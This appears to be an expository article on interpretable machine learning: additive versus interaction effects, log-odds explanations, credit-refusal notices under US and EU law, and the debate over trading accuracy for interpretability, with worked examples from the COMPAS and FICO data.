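Psychologists have spent much longer studying the related problem of how people learn a rule that involves several features. If people found additive rules much easier to learn, that would be a reason to keep explanations additive even when the model isn't.

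In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked participants to sort eight figures into two groups of four. The figures differed in shape, colour and size, with two options for each. Participants guessed the group of one figure at a time, learned whether they were right, and continued until they had mastered the rule. The table describes four of the six types of rule, using triangles, black and large as the example features. The additive share assumes that all eight figures are equally common.

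| Figures in the first group | Additive share | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Black ones | 100% | fastest |
| Black triangles and white squares | 0% | second |
| Those with at least two of the three features | 75% | slower |
| Those with an odd number of the three features | 0% | slowest |

The number of features in a rule seems to matter more for this order than additivity does. The second rule involves two features, and the slower ones involve three. Additivity doesn't explain the order, because people learned the second rule faster than the third. The second rule is a pure interaction, like the alarm that sounds when exactly one of two conditions holds, while the third is mostly additive and can be applied perfectly by counting features.

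However, Kurtz, Levering and colleagues (2013) found in *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures* that the advantage of the second rule depends on whether the instructions encourage people to look for a rule.

In *Information Integration in Multiple Cue Judgment*, Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008) studied how people predict a number rather than sort figures into groups. When the features' effects added up, people tended to estimate each effect and sum them. When the features combined by multiplication, people relied more on their memory of similar cases, much as a kernel method relies on similar training examples.

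These experiments all tested learning from examples, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations. They give some support to additive explanations of numerical predictions, which match how people already combine features. They also suggest that readers can handle an interaction between two features if it is stated as a simple rule, such as "the morning peak occurs only on working days". They give no evidence that people could handle a list of hundreds of interactions.

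### Why log-odds confuse readers

Even without interactions, a list of effects can be hard to use when the model adds them up in log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two loan applicants. Alice has a predicted risk of 10% and Bob 25%, and the lender treats anyone at 50% or above as high-risk. Both learn that one more unit of some feature adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by five.

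Alice's odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Multiplying by five gives 0.56, which is a risk of 0.56/1.56 = 36%. The same calculation takes Bob from 25% to 62.5%. Both applicants receive the same explanation, but only Bob becomes high-risk, because effects that are additive in log-odds interact on the probability scale.

Dervovic and colleagues tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at a bank on logistic models with only two features. In each of six scenarios, participants saw the coefficients, a starting case and its predicted risk, and had to say how the risk would change if one feature changed. They did the same for a linearised version, in which each feature's effect adds directly to the predicted probability.

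People could usually tell whether the risk would rise or fall, because the sign of the coefficient shows this. Judging the size of the change was much harder. For the logistic models, "don't know" was the most common answer and correct answers were the least common. For the linearised models, most answers were correct. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 23 to 50 percentage points.

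The researchers didn't tell participants which type of model they were looking at, so some of those who failed might have succeeded if they had known the formula. But a customer who receives a list of coefficients is unlikely to know it either.

Linearising a model means dividing every effect by about 5.2, adding the effects to a baseline, and setting any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. In the example, the feature then adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, which takes Alice to 41% and Bob to 56%. On public credit and bankruptcy data, linearising lowered the AUC by at most 0.003.

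The drawback is at the extremes, where any risk below about 7% becomes 0 and any risk above about 93% becomes 1. For some models, this affected roughly 80% of the predictions on one lender's data. A lender that only has to rank applicants could accept this, but one that sets interest rates by risk could not.

### What a list of reasons means for a refused applicant

People who are refused credit usually see only a short list of reasons, without plots or coefficients. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle them to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender may name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

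One method the commentary accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. This is easy with an additive scorecard, which gives points for each factor separately. A model with interactions doesn't, so the lender first has to divide each interaction's effect among the factors involved, for example with SHAP.

Suppose a lender requires 600 points, and an applicant with no problems would get 640. An applicant with high card balances and a short credit history gets 580 and is refused. The table shows three models that would give this score. The SHAP values are for a population in which half of all applicants have each problem, independently of the other.

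| How the model deducts points | SHAP value of each problem | Score if only the balances are paid off | Score if both problems are solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for each problem | −15 | 610 | 640 |
| 60 for having at least one problem | −7.5 | 580 | 640 |
| 60 for having both problems | −22.5 | 640 | 640 |

All three models produce the same notice, which lists high balances and a short credit history as the reasons. Under the first and third models, paying off the balances is enough to get the loan. Under the second, paying them off has no effect until the credit history is also long enough, which may take years. The notice is accurate in each case because both factors lowered the score, but an applicant who takes it as advice could spend money on a change that doesn't help.

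Printing the SHAP values wouldn't fix this, because an applicant scored by the second model might expect to gain 7.5 points for each problem solved, when the first solution adds nothing and the second adds 60.

The EU's AI Act gives people a broader right to explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act doesn't specify whether those elements must include interactions. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

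EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose credit assessment had led a phone company to refuse a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

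This kind of answer works for models with interactions because it comes from running the model on the changed case. Under the second model in the table, the applicant would learn that paying off the balances leaves the score at 580, while solving both problems raises it to 640. The lender has to test combinations as well as single changes, because testing only single changes would make it seem that nothing the applicant does can help. With ten factors that could each change in one way, there are 45 pairs to test, which takes a computer almost no time. The lender can then report only the few changes that would lead to approval and are realistic for the applicant.

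## Whether accuracy must be traded for interpretability

A lender that uses a readable model doesn't have to explain a black box to the applicants it rejects. The usual objection is that readable models predict less accurately. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for 25 years about how often this is true, and part of their disagreement is about which models count as readable.

### Accuracy first

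Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes a form for the process behind the data, usually a linear or logistic regression, and draws conclusions from the fitted coefficients. The other treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman, who invented random forests, thought that the first approach had led to many questionable conclusions, because a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to the process. He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, and proposed choosing the accurate model and then extracting information from it.

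*Statistical modeling* (Christensen, 2021) summarises an example about the survival of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of them and ranked two features as most important. A regression with only those two features misclassified 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives (20.6%). A random forest misclassified 12.3% and ranked two other features highest, and using either one alone gave an error of 14.3%. The logistic regression was easier to interpret, but it was less accurate and misleading about which features matter.

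The difference of five percentage points amounts to about eight patients, and the readable model was linear. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) objects that Breiman seems to have counted only linear models and CART trees as simple. CART, which he helped develop in 1984, chooses splits by rules of thumb and may miss a much better tree of the same size. A GAM can fit effects that a linear model can't, such as a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off.

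Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, made a similar objection in a comment published with Breiman's paper. He had tried to add interactions to a scorecard by adjusting it for different groups of customers, but none of these adjustments improved its accuracy on test data. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built for the same data. Breiman replied that this case was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

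### What a restriction can cost

Suppose that a wide class of models contains a smaller class that some audience accepts as interpretable. Every model in the smaller class also belongs to the wide one, so

lowest error in the interpretable class ≥ lowest error in the wide class

Under any definition of interpretability, considering only interpretable models can raise the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error by more, especially when data are scarce. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, therefore conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability is possible.

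The wide class can have lower estimation error than the interpretable class if it contains a nearly perfect model. Its estimation error can then fall in proportion to C/n, where C measures how many different patterns the class can fit and n is the number of cases. A class without such a model may only achieve √(C/n). Suppose C is 1,000 for the wide class and 100 for the interpretable one, with 100,000 cases. Ignoring constants, the estimation errors are 0.01 and 0.03, so the wide class is lower on both kinds of error. This can happen only when the outcome has very little noise.

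Restricting models to an interpretable form can also make a good one harder to find. Suppose a lender should approve a loan if at least one of three lists of conditions holds in full. Unless RP = NP, which most experts doubt, no fast algorithm can always learn such a rule in this form. A fast algorithm can learn the rule as a long list of requirements, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. This version gives the same decisions but isn't readable, because three lists of ten conditions become 1,000 requirements. In practice, Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly search for sparse models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

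### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns tabular data with meaningful features and decisions with serious consequences.

COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, uses more than 130 pieces of information, but a three-rule model had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The first two rules are interactions, so this readable model isn't additive. Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of a data-entry mistake. If clerks enter 1% of items wrongly, 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least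 one error.

The comparison is a strong argument against paying for a secret score but a weaker one against complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it.

In another project, which predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. By reading the models, analysts found errors in the data and false assumptions about the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Interpretability can therefore increase accuracy when analysts have time to revise their data. Explanations of black boxes sometimes help in this way also. One neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which identified the type of machine, and Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation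 would have exposed this.

Rudin's other main argument is that such explanations can't be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of the explanations are wrong. An explanation can also match the black box's predictions but use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, but may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

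This argument applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A lender can answer narrower questions exactly by running the model again, such as whether paying off a debt would change a decision. Rudin considers such answers insufficient for serious decisions, partly because the smallest change that would help may differ from person to person, and partly because a judge or doctor often has to combine the score with facts that aren't in the database.

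### Many models with the same accuracy

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared several models for predicting who would default on a loan. They used credit data that FICO had released for a competition in explaining black-box models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
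| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Small additive models for groups of features, combined | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so most of these differences could be due to chance. A decision tree with seven leaves and a GAM with 11 features both reached about 72%. The tree combines features along each path, while the GAM has no interactions, so their similar accuracy doesn't show whether default depends on interactions.

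The models also rely on different features. Scrambling one feature, an external estimate of risk, increased the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the logistic regression's by only 2%. So reading one of these models shows how that model works, but not necessarily why people default.

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define the Rashomon set of a class of models as all those whose training error is at most θ above the lowest in the class. The analyst chooses θ, for example one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class in this set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model.

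Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the Rashomon set and 460 are simple. If the simple models are spread through the class as if at random, the chance that at least one of them is in the set is 1 − 0.99^460, or 99%. If only 0.1% of the class is in the set, the chance is 37%.

Simple models aren't a random sample, however, and Semenova and colleagues call this version of the argument artificial. Their more realistic theorem assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that similar models have similar errors. The most accurate model therefore has a simple model close to it that is nearly as accurate, however small the Rashomon set is. A larger set guarantees that there are more simple models to choose from.

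The running example, f = x1 + (x2² − 1)/√2 + x1·x2, doesn't meet the first condition if "simple" means additive. The interaction has variance 1, so every additive model has a mean squared difference from f of at least 1 when the features are independent. Yet infinitely many models predict almost as well as f, since adding any tiny ripple to f makes a new one. Rudin writes that the Rashomon effect makes the trade-off vanish, but only if simple functions can represent the complex ones well enough. Additive functions can't represent f that well, but a pairwise GAM can.

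The theory can still help in deciding whether to search for a readable model. If several very different methods are about equally accurate on a dataset, as they are on the FICO data, the Rashomon set may be large, so the search is more likely to be worth the computing time.

### How noise helps simple models

Predictions about people are usually noisy, because whether someone falls ill or commits a crime depends partly on events nobody can foresee. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this noise is one reason simple models often do well.

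Part of the effect is arithmetic. If a model misclassifies a share e of cases when every label is correct, flipping a share ρ of the labels at random changes its error to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·e. The table compares a black box with an error of 2% and a GAM with an error of 8%.

| Labels flipped | Black box | GAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 6.0 points |
| 10% | 11.6% | 16.4% | 4.8 points |
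| 30% | 30.8% | 33.2% | 2.4 points |

With θ at three percentage points, the GAM is in the Rashomon set only at the highest noise level. Neither model changes with the noise, and the GAM still predicts the less likely outcome for 8% of people, but noise makes this harder to see in the test results.

Noise also increases estimation error. For a model with error rate e, whether it gets a case right has variance e(1 − e), and noise raises this from 0.02 to 0.21 for the black box in the table. Training error is then a less reliable guide to error on new cases, so a flexible model overfits more easily. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation will choose a simpler class of models. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is usually close to the best in accuracy, and some of these may be simpler still.

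Semenova and colleagues proved parts of this argument and tested others. When they added noise to four datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. When they flipped more of the labels in 12 datasets, up to 25%, the number of near-best trees of depth four rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Their simple models were shallow trees and sparse linear models, and a tree of depth four can contain four-way interactions, so the results support using small models but not necessarily additive ones.

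### Where the argument breaks down

Noise reduces the accuracy lost by leaving out an interaction but doesn't eliminate the loss. Suppose an alarm sounds when an odd number of three conditions hold, and each holds independently half the time. A GAM fitted in the usual way gives every case a probability of 50%, so it can only guess. The best additive score with a cut-off predicts an alarm when at most one condition holds, and it is wrong in the 25% of cases where none or all three hold. The correct rule is never wrong if the labels are clean. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the additive score is wrong 35% of the time and the correct rule 20%, so the difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 15. A person can easily read this rule, but no readable model of any kind could capture a rule that depends on hundreds of such combinations.

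Rudin and colleagues accept that Rashomon sets can be tiny when a complicated function determines the outcome without noise, unless the classes lie far apart. They mention that almost any method performs well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But when LeCun and colleagues tested methods on such digits, a neural network made far fewer errors than a linear classifier, a difference that matters for reading cheques. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) similarly say in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that GAMs lose performance on data dominated by high-order interactions but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

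Explaining an existing black box involves no noise, because the target is the model's own output. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect simpler explanations to be less faithful to the black box, even where they expect simpler models to predict as accurately as complex ones. In the running example, noise in the outcome shrinks the additive model's disadvantage in predicting it, but an additive description of the black box misses a third of the variance in its output, however noisy the outcome is.

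The noise argument also depends on analysts responding to overfitting by choosing a simpler model. They could instead use a tabular foundation model, whose training on millions of other tables lowers its estimation error without making it simple. In 2025, Rudin wrote that very complex neural networks hadn't "made a dent" on many noisy problems and couldn't. This is hard to reconcile with the TabArena leaderboard of October 2026, whose ratings imply that the best of these networks beat EBM on nearly every dataset. A defender could reasonably reply that ratings count wins and not their size, and that a small improvement may not justify a black box. But the defender would then be conceding that there is a trade-off and arguing only that it is small.

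### Interpretable to whom?

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether this happens depends on which models someone counts as accurate and which as interpretable.

The threshold θ determines which models count as accurate. For a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year, a model that is one percentage point less accurate than another makes 1,000 more mistakes a year. Treating the two models as equally accurate is a judgement about how much those mistakes matter.

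The other boundary depends on the reader. Rudin regards interpretability as specific to each field and cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. By this standard, even a GAM with 11 curves is too much to hold in mind. In 2025, Rudin instead described simple models as fitting on an index card or a piece of paper, a definition that includes many GAMs. Billa and colleagues found no objective way to compare interpretability across kinds of model, so they used substitutes such as the size of a tree. The well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the US defence research agency, has no units on either axis, and Rudin points out that it wasn't drawn from data.

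Interpretability can also be a matter of degree. Seet and colleagues imagine a model that incurs a penalty for each interaction in proportion to its order, and keeps an interaction only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Suppose the penalty is c times the order. The interaction in the running example reduces the squared error by 1 and has a penalty of 2c, so it stays if c is below 0.5. If it were a quarter as strong, it would reduce the squared error by only 0.0625 and would stay only if c were below about 0.03. The choice of c makes explicit how much accuracy someone would give up for a simpler model. Seet and colleagues expect such a model to be too slow to train for most practical problems.

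Some of Rudin's own algorithms use a similar penalty. They minimise a model's training error (the share of training cases it misclassifies) plus λ times its size, so with λ = 0.01 another rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. The penalty doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on new cases, because the rules it excludes may only fit noise.

The trade-off also depends on whether the features mean anything to the reader. Rudin's claim covers data that someone has already turned into meaningful features, and these can include interactions, as body mass index does by combining height and weight. The model then looks simple partly because an expert found the interaction beforehand. The external risk estimate in the FICO data also combines other information about the applicant. A GAM shows exactly how it uses this estimate, but not how the estimate was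 calculated.

Single pixels mean little in an image, so the neural network Rudin describes compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow. It was about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. People can see which parts it matched, but they can't read the deep network that measures the similarity. For AI safety, Seet and colleagues prefer a definition of interpretability that requires understanding the internal calculation. Under that definition, the model is only partly interpretable.

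Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. To enforce this, a regulator would have to define "equally accurate" and "interpretable". Rudin's weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This wouldn't settle the definitions, but it would make any difference in accuracy public.

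### Letting a black box find the interactions

An analyst can also use a black box for discovery and a readable model for decisions. Rudin and colleagues recommend fitting black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with a readable model. They suggest starting with a sparse GAM and moving to a pairwise GAM if necessary. The analyst can also use the black box to find interactions for the readable model, as in TabDistill. Because the black box plays no part in the final decisions, nobody has to explain it to the people those decisions affect.

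The main danger is that the readable model makes a false discovery look convincing. Suppose an analyst tests all 45 pairs of ten features for interactions, none exist, and each test has a false-positive rate of 5%. The analyst should expect about two false interactions and, if the tests are independent, has a 90% chance of finding at least one. Each would appear in the final model as a clear plot, and an expert might well think of a reason for it. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the interactions on one part of the data and checking them on another.

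Equally accurate black boxes may contain different interactions, and a separate sample doesn't solve this problem. Fitting several and keeping the interactions they share is safer than relying on one. Rudin and colleagues describe a similar method for single features, which calculates each feature's importance across all the good models for many resampled versions of the data.

The readable model may also recover only part of the black box's advantage in accuracy, particularly if that advantage comes from many weak interactions. The remaining difference on new data is how much accuracy is lost on that task by using the readable model instead of that black box. The people responsible for the decisions can then judge whether readability is worth the loss.

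Even when interpretable models are almost as accurate as black boxes, someone has to choose among them. One program listed the 1,365 best sparse decision trees for the COMPAS data, and Rudin and colleagues suggest that users pick one that fits their knowledge of the field. This lets experts reject a tree that makes no sense, but it also gives their preconceptions more influence. The German doctors who chose which plots to keep in a GAM agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance.
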